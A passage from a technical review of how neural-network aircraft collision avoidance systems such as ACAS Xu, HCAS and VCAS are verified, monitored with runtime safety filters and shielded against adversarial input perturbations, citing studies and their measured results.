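An aircraft is almost never exactly on a grid point. In the lookup above, the rounded position is nearly 1,000 feet from the measured one. Even when the range is exact, rounding the bearing can shift an intruder at 7,000 feet sideways by about 550 feet, which is more than the 500-foot horizontal threshold for an NMAC.

It is unclear whether rounding to the nearest grid point matters in practice. The alternative is interpolation, which blends the scores of the surrounding grid points according to how close they are. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*, a software guide, warns that the wrong interpolation scheme can result in collisions. Jia and Rinard consider rounding acceptable because it gave effective advisories in earlier simulations by Julian and colleagues. Researchers also disagree about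 what the original system does. Boniol and colleagues describe ACAS Xu as using the nearest table entry, while Christensen and colleagues describe the original tables as interpolated and say they deliberately departed from this by rounding. The study by Christensen and colleagues measures agreement, size and speed but includes no simulated encounters, so it doesn't show how many NMACs the rounding might cause or prevent.

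The box method avoids rounding wherever the network is used, because it covers every value inside a box that passed, but it accepts more answers as correct. In the study by Damour and colleagues, the table gave a single advisory for 87% of the boxes. For the rest it gave at least two, and the network may return any of them anywhere in the box. If the table gives strong left at one corner and strong right at another, the network can pass the test and still switch between them within the box.

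This affects how each method responds to a small change in the input, whether from sensor noise or from an attacker:

- **With boxes**, no change can alter the advisory if the input stays inside a box that passed and has only one permitted advisory. In a box with several, a very small change might reverse the turn.
- **With rounding**, most small changes have no effect. The measured range can drift from 6,001 to 7,999 feet and the network still receives 7,000. At 8,000 feet, though, a change of one foot moves the network's input by 2,000 feet, and the advisory may change with it.

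Both methods rule out wrong answers in small sets of inputs that testing missed, an error that makes neural networks hard to trust. With rounding, the system can return only the table's advisory for a nearby grid point. Neither method can stop the advisory from changing near a border between two advisory regions, because the table's own advisory changes there.

The safety net can also miss errors because it checks the network's inputs but not its outputs. If an attacker alters the data after the check module has read it, the module looks up the correct state, finds no entry and runs the network. The network then works on the altered state and may give the wrong advisory.

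### Does the network still save memory?

Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB or more that a full ACAS X table would need. The HCAS safety net is almost three orders of magnitude smaller than that, and the VCAS one is slightly more than one order smaller. But HCAS and VCAS are not the full system, and their own tables are much closer in size to the safety nets: about eight times as large for HCAS and five times for VCAS.

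Even this comparison favors the safety nets, since those tables hold a score for every advisory and the safety nets return only the best one. A plain list of the best advisory at each grid point, stored in one byte each, would give the same answers without a network. It would take 2.2 MB for HCAS and 36 MB for VCAS, less than the safety net in both cases. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS safety net to 20 MiB. The VCAS list could also shrink to about 18 MB, because half a byte is enough to distinguish nine advisories.

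So at this scale the network is not worth using. It could be on a larger grid, where a plain list becomes unwieldy, but the number of stored corrections grows too. If the networks missed 0.35% of points, as in HCAS, each part of the full ACAS Xu problem would need 4.2 million corrections for its 1.2 billion states. In the compact format, these would take up about 88 MB per part, or 3.5 GB for 40 parts, whereas the latest flight management computer that Christensen and colleagues cite has 512 MB of memory. The actual error rate may well be higher, because the full table is more complicated.

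Boniol and colleagues make a similar comparison for the ACAS Xu tables they compressed into decision diagrams. Their figure for networks with a safety net, at least 65 MB per table, comes from Clavière's doctoral thesis, which held one of the table's inputs fixed. The diagrams are exact and need at most 2.8 MB, so they seem the better way to copy the winning advisories.

### Building safety rules into the last layer

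A safety net needs the table's answer for every state. Engineers can also write a few rules that the network must never break and force its output to comply. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) does this with an extra final layer. The rules come from the Reluplex study by Katz and colleagues, which proposed ten for ACAS Xu. The layer can handle nine of them, which restrict how the advisories rank when the input meets a given condition.

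The layer receives the network's input and its five scores. If the scores already satisfy every rule that applies, they pass through unchanged. Otherwise, the layer searches for a ranking that satisfies all of those rules and reassigns the same five scores to match it, keeping the network's first choice on top whenever the rules allow. The layer would return no advisory if no ranking satisfied the rules, but the nine ACAS Xu rules never conflict in this way.

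Leino and colleagues give an example with a distant intruder that is much slower than the ownship. The rule for this case is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

| | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's scores | 100 | 900 | 300 | 140 | 500 |
| Corrected scores | 300 | 900 | 140 | 100 | 500 |

Weak left is the selected advisory both before and after the correction. The correction still matters because ACAS X combines the scores from several possible states, so a score that is wrongly low in one state can change which advisory is selected.

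Of the 45 original ACAS Xu networks, 36 violated at least one rule that applied to them. With the new layer, all 45 satisfy the nine rules for every input by design, so nobody has to verify each network. The layer added 0.26 milliseconds per advisory on a desktop computer with a graphics card. This made each prediction up to eight times slower, but the delay hardly matters for a system that acts once a second.

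Leino and colleagues also report 100% accuracy, against about 94% for ART, a method that builds the rules into training. The original training data were not public, so they tested each network on 5,000 random inputs and treated the original network's advisory as the correct answer. The 100% score therefore means that the layer did not change the winning advisory for any test input, and it does not measure how often the networks match the table.

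The layer's protection depends on its rules, and some of them are very narrow. One forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, but it applies only at ranges of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the ownship flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The gap then closes at about 1,940 feet per second or faster, so the intruder crosses the 300-foot band in under a sixth of a second. A system that updates once a second will usually miss the band. If it gives an advisory there, the aircraft are less than a second from collision and a turn will hardly help.

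The rule also doesn't specify which way to turn. When the layer removes "clear of conflict" from first place, it keeps as much of the network's ranking as it can, so the advisory that moves up may be a turn towards the intruder. The layer leaves the network's output unchanged when the conditions of none of the nine rules are met.

Later research extended the idea to outputs that vary smoothly, such as a steering or thrust command. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) describes HardNet, a layer that adjusts a network's output to satisfy a set of linear limits, which can depend on the input. *CAffNet* (2026) also deals with such limits. Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues fit a network and its safety layer into about 36 KiB of a small microcontroller's storage in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), so the size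 of such a layer need not be an obstacle. However, like barrier-function filters, these layers are poorly suited to choosing among five advisories.

### Agreement with a table is not the same as safety

A complete safety net catches every error at the grid points, if "error" means a difference from the table. This guarantee is weaker than a guarantee that the aircraft will not collide, but it is valuable to a regulator who has already accepted the table. Christensen and colleagues match it to objectives set by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.

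Katz and colleagues mention that a network can sometimes outperform the table because its output varies smoothly between grid points. A safety net that rounds its inputs removes any such advantage along with the network's errors.

The safety net also copies the table's faults. Boniol and colleagues found that the ACAS Xu tables themselves break several of the ten rules from the Reluplex study. Where a table breaks a rule, the two methods in this section work against each other, because a safety net restores the table's advisory while a self-correcting layer may override it. An engineer who wanted to use both would first have to decide whether the table or the rule is right.

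A correct advisory in each state also does not prove that a whole encounter ends safely. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) followed the early ACAS Xu networks through complete encounters and found collisions. A safety net would replace some of the advisories that led to these collisions, but we cannot tell from agreement rates whether that would prevent them.

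The guarantee is even narrower when the intruder's position is uncertain, because ACAS X then averages the scores over several possible states. Suppose the tracker gives equal weight to two states. In the first, a left turn scores 10 and a right turn 9. In the second, left scores 2 and right 8. The averages are 6 for left and 8.5 for right, so ACAS X turns right. The safety nets of Christensen and colleagues store only the highest-scoring advisory for each state, here left for the first and right for the second, which isn't enough to choose between them. Their 100% agreement therefore applies to a single known state, and if that state is wrong, the safety net returns the table's advisory for the wrong state.

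Networks trained by reinforcement learning have no table to agree with, so engineers cannot build a safety net for them at all.

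## How can a monitor work out whether an advisory is safe?

An engineer can judge an advisory without a table of right answers by working out which paths the two aircraft could take after it is issued. If none of those paths ends in an NMAC, the advisory is safe, even if it came from a network trained by trial and error.

There are two main ways to check whether an advisory is safe. One is to compute a reachable set, which contains every state the aircraft could reach within given limits on their motion. The other is to use the equations of motion to prove a formula that distinguishes safe advisories from unsafe ones. So far, researchers have mostly used these methods at design time, to check a table or a set of networks before flight. They often only suggest running the same check as a monitor during an encounter.

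### Following every path forward

Julian and Kochenderfer used reachable sets to check HCAS and VCAS at design time. They first cut the input space into small cells, 653,600 of them for VCAS. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The reachable set starts with every cell in which an intruder could first appear.
2. For each cell in the set, a verification tool called ReluVal finds all the advisories the network might give there. Any advisory that the tool cannot rule out counts as possible.
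3. For each possible advisory, the equations of motion give the range of positions and speeds the aircraft could have one second later.
4. Every cell that overlaps this range joins the set for the next second, and the calculation returns to step 2.

It stops when the set contains an NMAC or no longer changes. If it stops because the set no longer changes, the system is safe for encounters of any length, provided the aircraft stay within the assumed limits. Steps 2 to 4 include some states that the aircraft could never reach, so an NMAC in the set does not prove that a real one is possible.

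The ReluVal step took 5.5 hours of processor time for VCAS and 227 hours for HCAS, which has 74 million cells.

### How far the pilot may depart from the model

For VCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer assumed that the intruder stays level and that the pilot responds to a climb advisory by accelerating upwards at 12.2 feet per second squared, give or take a margin δ. They then widened δ until they could no longer prove that the aircraft would avoid a near mid-air collision (NMAC), defined as being less than 100 feet apart vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

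| δ (ft/s²) | Smallest vertical separation when the aircraft lose horizontal separation | Proved safe? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | Yes |
| 2 | 215 ft | Yes |
| 4 | 113 ft | Yes |
| 5 | 101 ft | Yes |
| 6 | 12 ft | No |

With δ at 5, the proof allows the pilot to accelerate at between 7.2 and 17.2 feet per second squared. This includes the whole range of about 8.3 to 16 that the designers assumed when they computed the table, so the proof covers every response to a climb advisory that they planned for. When the advisory is "clear of conflict", the proof allows a narrower range than the table's model, with the pilot accelerating up or down at 8 feet per second squared rather than 10.7.

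A slow response caused more trouble than a weak one. When the pilot could be up to three seconds behind, NMACs became reachable even with δ at zero. Suppose the intruder is slightly above and the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. The ownship passes through the intruder's altitude, the network reverses its advice, and the pilot is again following the old advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer fixed this with an online cost, a penalty added to the network's scores during flight. They modelled it as a rule that keeps the previous advisory whenever the network would reverse for a second time. With this rule, the proof succeeded despite the three-second delay, and the networks did not need retraining.

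HCAS has much less room for error. The proof fixes the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, and it holds only with δ at zero, which means the intruder must fly exactly straight, and so must the ownship whenever the advisory is "clear of conflict". Under those conditions the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart, but a slight increase in δ brought an NMAC into the reachable set. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for alerting, recomputed the table and retrained the networks. The new networks alert more often and are safe with δ at 0.2 degrees per second, which is still very small compared with a weak turn of 1.5 degrees per second. When both aircraft had the same speed, the proof failed altogether, because no resolver can stop an intruder that manoeuvres as well as the ownship from chasing it into an NMAC.

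Julian and Kochenderfer also asked how late HCAS can start to act. If the intruder first appears outside a circle with a radius of 6,800 feet, centred 4,800 feet ahead of the ownship, the networks avoid every NMAC. The proof fails for a circle with a radius of 6,000 feet, centred 4,000 feet ahead. A monitor could use such a boundary to decide when it has to intervene, although they used it to show that the analysis can skip distant states.

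### The original ACAS Xu networks

The 45 ACAS Xu networks are larger than the HCAS networks and handle much higher speeds. Clavière and colleagues checked them for the fast encounter described earlier, in which the intruder flies straight and the sensors first detect it at 8,000 feet. They divided the intruder's possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 pieces and followed each for up to 20 seconds.

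Their calculation covers every moment between one advisory and the next, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer's calculation moves in one-second steps. At a closing speed of 1,300 feet per second, the intruder could cross the 1,000-foot width of the collision circle between two checks.

After 12 days of computing, Clavière and colleagues had proved the networks safe for 90.3% of the starting states. The share was about 75% for intruders approaching from the left or right and 85% to 100% for those from other directions. The networks may still be safe in some of the unproved states. Some states, such as the exactly head-on case, cannot be proved safe for any network.

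Clavière and colleagues suggest a monitor that would switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in a state that has not been proved safe. The monitor would need only one lookup, when the sensors first detect the intruder. The researchers did not build the monitor, and their map of states proved safe covers only one pair of speeds.

### Working backwards from the collision

Bak and Tran, in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, ran the calculation in reverse for the same 45 networks. They started from every possible NMAC, which they defined as two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. For each one, they found the states one second earlier that could have led to it under the advisory the networks would have given. They repeated this step until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760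 feet apart, where the networks are not yet active. A path that goes back that far is a complete encounter ending in an NMAC.

To keep the number of cases finite, Bak and Tran rounded the state before each network run, at first rounding position to the nearest 500 feet. Whenever they found an unsafe path, they simulated it again with the original networks and no rounding. They also assumed conditions that favored the networks: the measurements were perfect, the ownship followed each advisory at once, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed.

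The first real NMAC turned up in less than a minute. Two of the cases point to different faults:

- **A turn back into danger.** The intruder was catching up from behind, and the ownship was already moving away from its line of flight. The networks turned the ownship back into the intruder's path.
- **A jump in the input.** A few seconds before the NMAC, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right, just as the bearing passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, but to a network they are as far apart as two bearings can be. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

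Random simulation would have revealed little of this. Bak and Tran found an average of about 17 near mid-air collisions per batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters when the aircraft were at the same altitude, and one in roughly every 14 batches when the altitude difference was changing. Nearly all the simulated failures combined a slow ownship with a very fast intruder. None had an intruder slower than 927 feet per second, but the backward search found a failure with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second.

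Bak and Tran could prove safety only for the networks with rounded inputs, and only for restricted speeds. One proof covers ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and took 32 minutes on a large server. Another covers only the two fixed speeds from the HCAS proof, 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder, and took about a minute. At ownship speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they again found an NMAC that also occurred without rounding. As with the safety nets that round their inputs, these proofs apply to an aircraft only if its system rounds the same way.

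### A value function that leaves the network out

These proofs cover one set of networks and would have to be redone if the networks were retrained. A monitor is more useful if its test does not depend on the network. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability provides such a test by computing what the best possible controller could still achieve from each state.

Let ℓ(s) be the safety margin in state s. For two aircraft at the same altitude, this could be their distance minus 500 feet, so that a negative margin is an NMAC. The value V(s) is the smallest margin that will occur from now on if the ownship always acts as well as it can and the intruder always does the worst thing its limits allow. In one-second steps, it satisfies:

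V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max_a min_d V(f(s, a, d)) }

Here a is the ownship's action, d is everything the ownship does not control, such as the intruder's turns and the wind, and f gives the next state. A computer can start with V equal to ℓ everywhere and apply the rule repeatedly until the values converge. In continuous time, the rule becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation, which gives the method its name.

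The computer does this heavy work at design time. In flight, the standard filter applies a short rule to each action a that the network proposes:

- If min_d V(f(s, a, d)) ≥ 0, pass the action.
- Otherwise, replace it with the action for which min_d V(f(s, a, d)) is highest.

Suppose the worst-case next values are −40 feet for "clear of conflict", 10 for weak left, 60 for strong left, −90 for weak right and −150 for strong right. If the network outputs weak left, the filter passes it, even though strong left would leave a larger margin. If the network outputs "clear of conflict" or either right turn, the filter substitutes strong left.

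The states with V ≥ 0 make up the recoverable region of the Simplex architecture, for the best fallback that the aircraft's limits allow. V also provides the margin that control barrier functions need, one for which a permitted command always exists, because from any state where V is not negative, at least one action keeps it that way.

The computer has to store V on a grid, which limits the method to problems with few variables. With fixed speeds and equal altitudes, an encounter has three variables: the intruder's position in two directions and its relative heading. A grid with 100 values for each variable has a million points. Letting both speeds vary raises the number to 10 billion.

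The limits assumed for the intruder's motion matter just as much. Wide limits make the monitor override advisories early. If the designer assumes straight flight, the guarantee no longer holds once the intruder turns.

### Safe regions from the equations of motion

For vertical advisories, a formula can replace the grid. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues derived a safe region for each advisory of the airliner version of ACAS X. If the intruder is inside the region and the pilot follows the advisory, no NMAC can occur. They used the same NMAC threshold as Julian and Kochenderfer.

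In the simplest case, the aircraft approach head-on, the intruder is level, and the pilot responds immediately to an advisory to climb at a rate of at least v_f. Let h be the intruder's height above the ownship, v the ownship's present vertical speed, a its vertical acceleration, and τ the time until the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally. If there is enough time to reach v_f before then, the advisory is safe when:

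h < v_f τ − (v_f − v)² / (2a) − 100

The first term is the height the ownship would gain if it climbed at v_f from the start. The second subtracts the height it doesn't gain while accelerating to v_f, and the third is the vertical NMAC threshold. A pilot who climbs faster than v_f ends up higher, so an intruder that starts below this limit stays safely below the ownship.

For example, an ownship in level flight might receive an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. It accelerates at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared, and will be within 500 feet of the intruder horizontally in 10 seconds. At the full climb rate it would gain 250 feet in that time, but it loses 39 feet of that while accelerating, so it gains 211 feet. The climb is therefore safe if the intruder is less than 111 feet above the ownship's present altitude, which leaves more than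 100 feet between them vertically.

A delay in the pilot's response changes the answer substantially. Suppose the pilot takes three seconds to respond and might accelerate the aircraft downwards at a third of g in the meantime, the worst case Jeannin and colleagues allow for in one of their comparisons. After 10 seconds the ownship could be 76 feet below its starting altitude, so the climb is guaranteed safe only if the intruder is at least 176 feet below the ownship at the start.

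The complete formula has several cases, including one for an ownship that is still descending when the advisory comes. Jeannin and colleagues proved it with KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about systems combining continuous motion with discrete decisions. They also proved that encounters at any angle reduce to the head-on case. In the proof, they assumed that neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed, and that the intruder's vertical speed stays constant.

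### Checking the ACAS X table

Jeannin and colleagues first compared their regions with 4.46 million head-on states in a July 2014 version of the ACAS X table. The table's advisory was inside the safe region for 99% of them. Of the 44,306 exceptions, 11,524 had no safe advisory because the aircraft were already too close. In the other 32,782, a different advisory would have been safe.

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), by the same team, extended the check to all 648.6 billion grid points of the next version. With a three-second pilot delay, it found 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3% of the points), where the table's advisory failed the test although a safe one existed. The other 97.7% include states for which no advisory passes the test, so they are not all proved safe.

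In a longer comparison from 2017, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues separated the two groups. Among about 196 billion states in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", they counted around 15 billion counterexamples and 10 to 13 billion states without any safe advisory, depending on the assumptions about the pilot. That leaves 85% to 87% of these states, in which they proved the table's advisory safe.

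In one counterexample from the 2015 check, the advisory itself creates the danger. The ownship is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and the intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. Without an advisory, they would cross in altitude and pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off, the intruder descends to within 67 feet of the ownship's altitude about 20 seconds later. The team traced the fault largely to the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the ACAS X developers began to improve that estimate.

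Many other counterexamples are less serious, because the test assumes the pilot follows the first advisory forever, but ACAS X can strengthen or reverse it a second later. When the developers ran encounters based on the counterexamples through the full system, later advisories resolved many of them.

Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a looser condition, called safeable. An advisory is safeable if the pilot can follow it for a short time and the strongest follow-up advisory, up or down, would still prevent an NMAC. This resembles the Simplex test of whether a fallback could still recover. In the complete table, the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, and another 11 to 14 billion states had no safeable advisory. By subtraction, about 98% of the table passed.

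The remaining failures deserve more attention because no later advisory is guaranteed to correct them. In one, both aircraft are descending 1,500 feet apart, with 300 feet between them vertically. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent, although a climb would have avoided the intruder. The ownship is already descending at 2,000 feet per minute and the strongest descent advisory is 2,500, so strengthening the advisory later would add too little speed to correct the mistake.

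This exhaustive check covers only the grid points. ACAS X interpolates between them, so it can select an advisory inside a cell that it would not select at any of the cell's corners. The formula applies to any state, including those between grid points.

The check is suitable for a monitor. The 2017 comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores, or roughly half a millisecond of processor time per state. The 2015 paper proposes three ways to use the regions: build them into the optimisation that produces the table, add a penalty for unproved advisories in flight, or check the final advisory and replace it if it fails. The third would be a runtime monitor with a fallback. At the time, the team was still discussing these options with the ACAS X developers. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) continues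 this line of proof with hybrid games, which model players with different aims making choices during the encounter.

### From the table to the networks

To verify the networks, researchers have to check whole regions of the input space instead of grid points. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, did this at design time for an early set of nine VCAS networks. The safeable regions have curved boundaries, but their solver, Reluplex, can handle only straight ones. They therefore replaced each curve with short straight lines, always making the unsafe area slightly too large, and used Reluplex to check whether the network ever gives an unsafeable advisory where a safeable one exists.

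Reluplex found a counterexample in 3,957 of 42,032 queries. Two-thirds of the counterexamples were "clear of conflict" advisories, and when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", they clustered about seven seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. Some are real weaknesses, in which the network gives no alert although a collision is close. Others result from an unreasonably strict test. In places, the regions where a climb and a descent are safeable touch at a single point. To pass, a network would have to switch between the two advisories at exactly that point, which no approximation of a table will do reliably.

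Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, removed the need for approximate boundaries in the final answer. Their method starts with the safety proof by Jeannin and colleagues and checks one condition:

for every state covered by the proof, the network's advisory must be one that the proof permits in that state

If this holds, the original proof carries over to the network for encounters of any length. A technique called ModelPlex uses the proof to derive a formula for which advisories are permitted. An aircraft could evaluate that formula in flight as a monitor, one state at a time. Teuber and colleagues instead check the formula at design time for all states at once. They first search for violations using straight-line approximations, then use exact arithmetic to discard false alarms.

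The tests covered eight VCAS networks of the same design, one for each previous advisory except "clear of conflict", with the intruder in level flight.

| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with an unsafe advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0 |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 |
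| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the pilot is following an advisory to climb when the network reverses it to a descent, and a near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs six seconds later.

The two safe results are limited in scope. Teuber and colleagues left out "clear of conflict" advisories, which caused most of the failures in the linearised check. Each previous advisory has its own network, so an encounter can move from a safe network to an unsafe one as soon as the advisory changes. A partial search also found counterexamples for the two safe networks when the intruder was climbing or descending.

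These findings are compatible with Julian and Kochenderfer's proof that VCAS is safe, because the two studies examined different networks and different sets of states. Julian and Kochenderfer followed encounters from the beginning, so they counted only states that could arise under the networks' own advisories. Teuber and colleagues checked every state in which safety is still possible, including some that the networks might never let an encounter reach. Their stricter test is better for a monitor that has to deal with an attacker, because an altered input early in an encounter could bring the aircraft into states that never arise in normal operation.

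The list of unsafe regions may be as useful as the proofs. Teuber and colleagues suggest using it to retrain the networks or to design a fallback for those regions, but they did neither for VCAS.

### The measured state has to be right

All of these methods take the state of the encounter as given. Jeannin and colleagues' comparison assumes exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and velocities, which they call unrealistic. Bak and Tran also exclude sensor noise. Of these studies, only Julian and Kochenderfer's allows for measurement error, and only up to a known limit. Allowing for the 5% position error that made their HCAS proof fail also made the network analysis about 100 times slower.

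A monitor can approve an unsafe advisory if its measurement of the state is wrong. In the climb example, the formula approves the climb if the intruder is less than 111 feet above the ownship. Suppose the measured height difference is zero but the intruder is really 200 feet higher. The monitor approves the advisory, the ownship climbs 211 feet in 10 seconds, and the two aircraft pass 11 feet apart vertically. The formula and its proof are correct, but the monitor applied them to the wrong height difference.

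The monitor can easily allow for a known error bound. If the measured height difference can be wrong by up to 50 feet, the monitor lowers the limit from 111 to 61 feet, which makes it reject some safe climbs. Filters that allow for errors in the state estimate generalise this idea. In the example, though, the error was 200 feet, and a monitor that allowed for 50 would still have approved the climb.

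## Do shields stop errors that an attacker provokes?

A network that gives good advisories in ordinary encounters may give a bad one when an attacker chooses its input. Some of the monitors described so far should still catch the bad advisory, because their proofs do not depend on how the network behaves. Other guards are trained on examples, so only tests can show how well they work. In both cases, the protection depends on whether the attacker can change the numbers the network receives, the command it sends or the way another aircraft flies.

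### Wrong advisories near the borders

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that small changes to certain manually chosen inputs leave an ACAS Xu network's advisory the same. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used data to choose whole regions of inputs instead. It took 2.66 million inputs with known advisories for one of the 45 networks and grouped neighbouring inputs, splitting each group until all its members had the same advisory. The advisory should be the same throughout the region covered by a dense group, so any input there that produces a different one is an adversarial perturbation.

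This gave about 7,100 groups with more than one member. Gopinath and colleagues ran Reluplex on the 40 densest, for up to 12 hours each:

- In 18 groups, it proved that no input in the checked region changes the advisory.
- In 6, it found an input that does.
- In 9, it ruled out some wrong advisories and ran out of time on the others.
- In 3, it ran out of time on all of them.

The paper gives no result for the remaining four. Each group fills a sphere, but Reluplex can handle only flat-sided shapes, so the proofs cover only a diamond-like region inside the sphere. With five inputs, that region takes up about 5% of the sphere's volume.

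The networks' developers then proposed a stricter test, which fixed the intruder's relative heading and both aircraft's speeds to match nearby inputs that the network gets right, and let only range and bearing vary. Four of the six groups still contained a wrong advisory. In three of the four examples that Gopinath and colleagues illustrate, the network advises a strong turn in the opposite direction from the correct turn.

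Experts on ACAS Xu accepted the examples as valid but called them small-range or border cases, not crucial enough to worry about. That is reasonable for accidental errors, because an encounter rarely stays close to a border for long and the next advisory comes a second later. The experts' judgment is less reassuring if an attacker can wait until an encounter is near a border or keep altering the input. Gopinath and colleagues checked single advisories, not whole encounters, so their results do not show whether any of these errors would lead to an NMAC.

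### A few well-timed attacks

In *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) simulated whole flights in two dimensions. One aircraft flies to a target and crosses several fixed routes on the way, each with another aircraft on it. At each step, the resolver receives the positions and speeds of the three nearest aircraft and can turn its own aircraft left or right, change its speed, or do both.

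The resolver has a built-in safety check. One network scores each action for progress towards the target, and a second scores it for safety. The resolver discards any action whose safety score is below a threshold, then takes the remaining action with the highest total score. With ten routes and no attacker, this resolver collided in 2.0% of 500 runs, against 11.8% for a similar one without the safety network. It also took longer to arrive, averaging 316 steps instead of 217. Wang and colleagues equate a collision with an NMAC but do not give the distance they used to define one.

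In the next experiment, the attacker knew the internals of both networks and could slightly alter the state they received. When the attacker chose which time steps to alter, altering 25% of them caused as many collisions as altering all of them. Altering 10% was enough to cause as many conflicts (losses of the required separation). A detector that waits for a long run of suspicious inputs could therefore miss the attack.

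The built-in check did not prevent this, because it reads the same altered state and the attacker targeted it directly. Wang and colleagues compared four resolvers, and only the one with the best safety record had results that changed markedly as the timed attacks became more frequent. They explain that an attacker can use this resolver's accurate safety scores to find when an error will do most harm. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the resolvers without a safety network faced a different version of the attack and had more collisions to begin with. Even so, the check works well in normal flight but gave little protection once the attacker could read its scores.

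Panda and Guo (2023), at Cranfield University, studied drone conflict resolution under attack and with randomly lost messages between aircraft in *Fragility impact of RL based advanced air mobility under gradient attacks*. They compared a safety-aware network with a plain one on conflicts, collisions and fuel use, and concluded that the findings should guide changes in how such networks learn. The same group later built the defence into training, for example in *Action robust reinforcement learning for air mobility deconfliction against conflict induced spoofing* (Panda and Guo, 2024) and *Curriculum-Guided Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for Secure UAV Deconfliction under Observation-Space Attacks* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025).

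### Switching between hardened networks

One drawback of training against attacks is that the network that copes best with a weak attack may not cope best with a strong one. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, trained four networks while a simulated adversary controlled 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of each action. The network trained at 30% usually performed best, but the one trained at 20% did better at one attack strength.

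The system therefore switches between these four and an ordinary network. It favours the one whose estimates the attack has recently disturbed least, and gives older results less weight. In 100 simulated flights past four moving obstacles, with an attacker altering the input, it produced about 5% more conflict-free flights than a network trained against an adversary, and about 10% more than another robust training method.

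Panda and Guo prove that, in the long run, the switching rule settles on the best of the available networks. This is much weaker than a proof that the drone stays clear of other aircraft. All five networks might fail in the same encounter, and an encounter may end before the rule settles. Unlike Simplex, the system has no verified fallback.

### A learned shield on an F-16 model

Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, built a shield for cases in which engineers know neither the controller's inner workings nor the equations of motion. It takes three steps:

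1. A search program looks near the states of a safe simulated run for states from which the controller would end up breaking a safety limit.
2. The runs it collects, safe and unsafe, train a detector to tell dangerous states from safe ones.
3. A second network, the auxiliary policy, trains to bring the system back to states that the detector classifies as safe.

In operation, the detector checks the current state. If the state looks dangerous, the auxiliary policy takes over. Otherwise, the original controller stays in control. This is laid out like a Simplex system, except that the monitor and fallback are both learned.

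One test system was a 16-variable F-16 model whose neural controller had to keep the jet level and within speed and attitude limits. When Xiong and colleagues picked nearby states at random, 0.01% of runs ended unsafely. Their directed search raised this to 2.60%, so random testing would have missed most of these failures.

They first counted how many attacks on the original controller the shield countered, then ran the search again on the shielded system and counted how many unsafe states the search could still find. They tested some of the robots with several controllers; for each robot, the table gives results for the controller trained by the same method as the F-16's.

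| System | Unsafe runs without the shield | Attacks countered | Reduction in unsafe states when the search was repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 2.60% | 96.4% | 96.69% |
| Large helicopter | 0.26% | 100% | 100% |
| Eight-vehicle platoon | 4.13% | 100% | 100% |
| Four-legged robot | 11.78% | 88.7% | 91.39% |
| One-legged robot | 5.27% | 97.8% | 27.97% |
| Humanoid robot | 2.00% | 91.9% | 22.93% |

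The repeated search is the harder test because it can exploit weaknesses in the shield as well as in the controller. On the one-legged robot, the shield countered nearly every attack on the old controller, but the repeated search still found 72% as many unsafe states as before. The F-16 shield did far better. If its reduction applies to the 2.60% rate, about 0.09% of runs would still end unsafely.

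Xiong and colleagues do not claim a guarantee. The system cannot recover from some states, whatever action it takes, and the detector learned only from attacks that the search found. The F-16 tests also involved no other aircraft, so they do not show how such a shield would deal with an intruder.

### Disturbed is not the same as deceived

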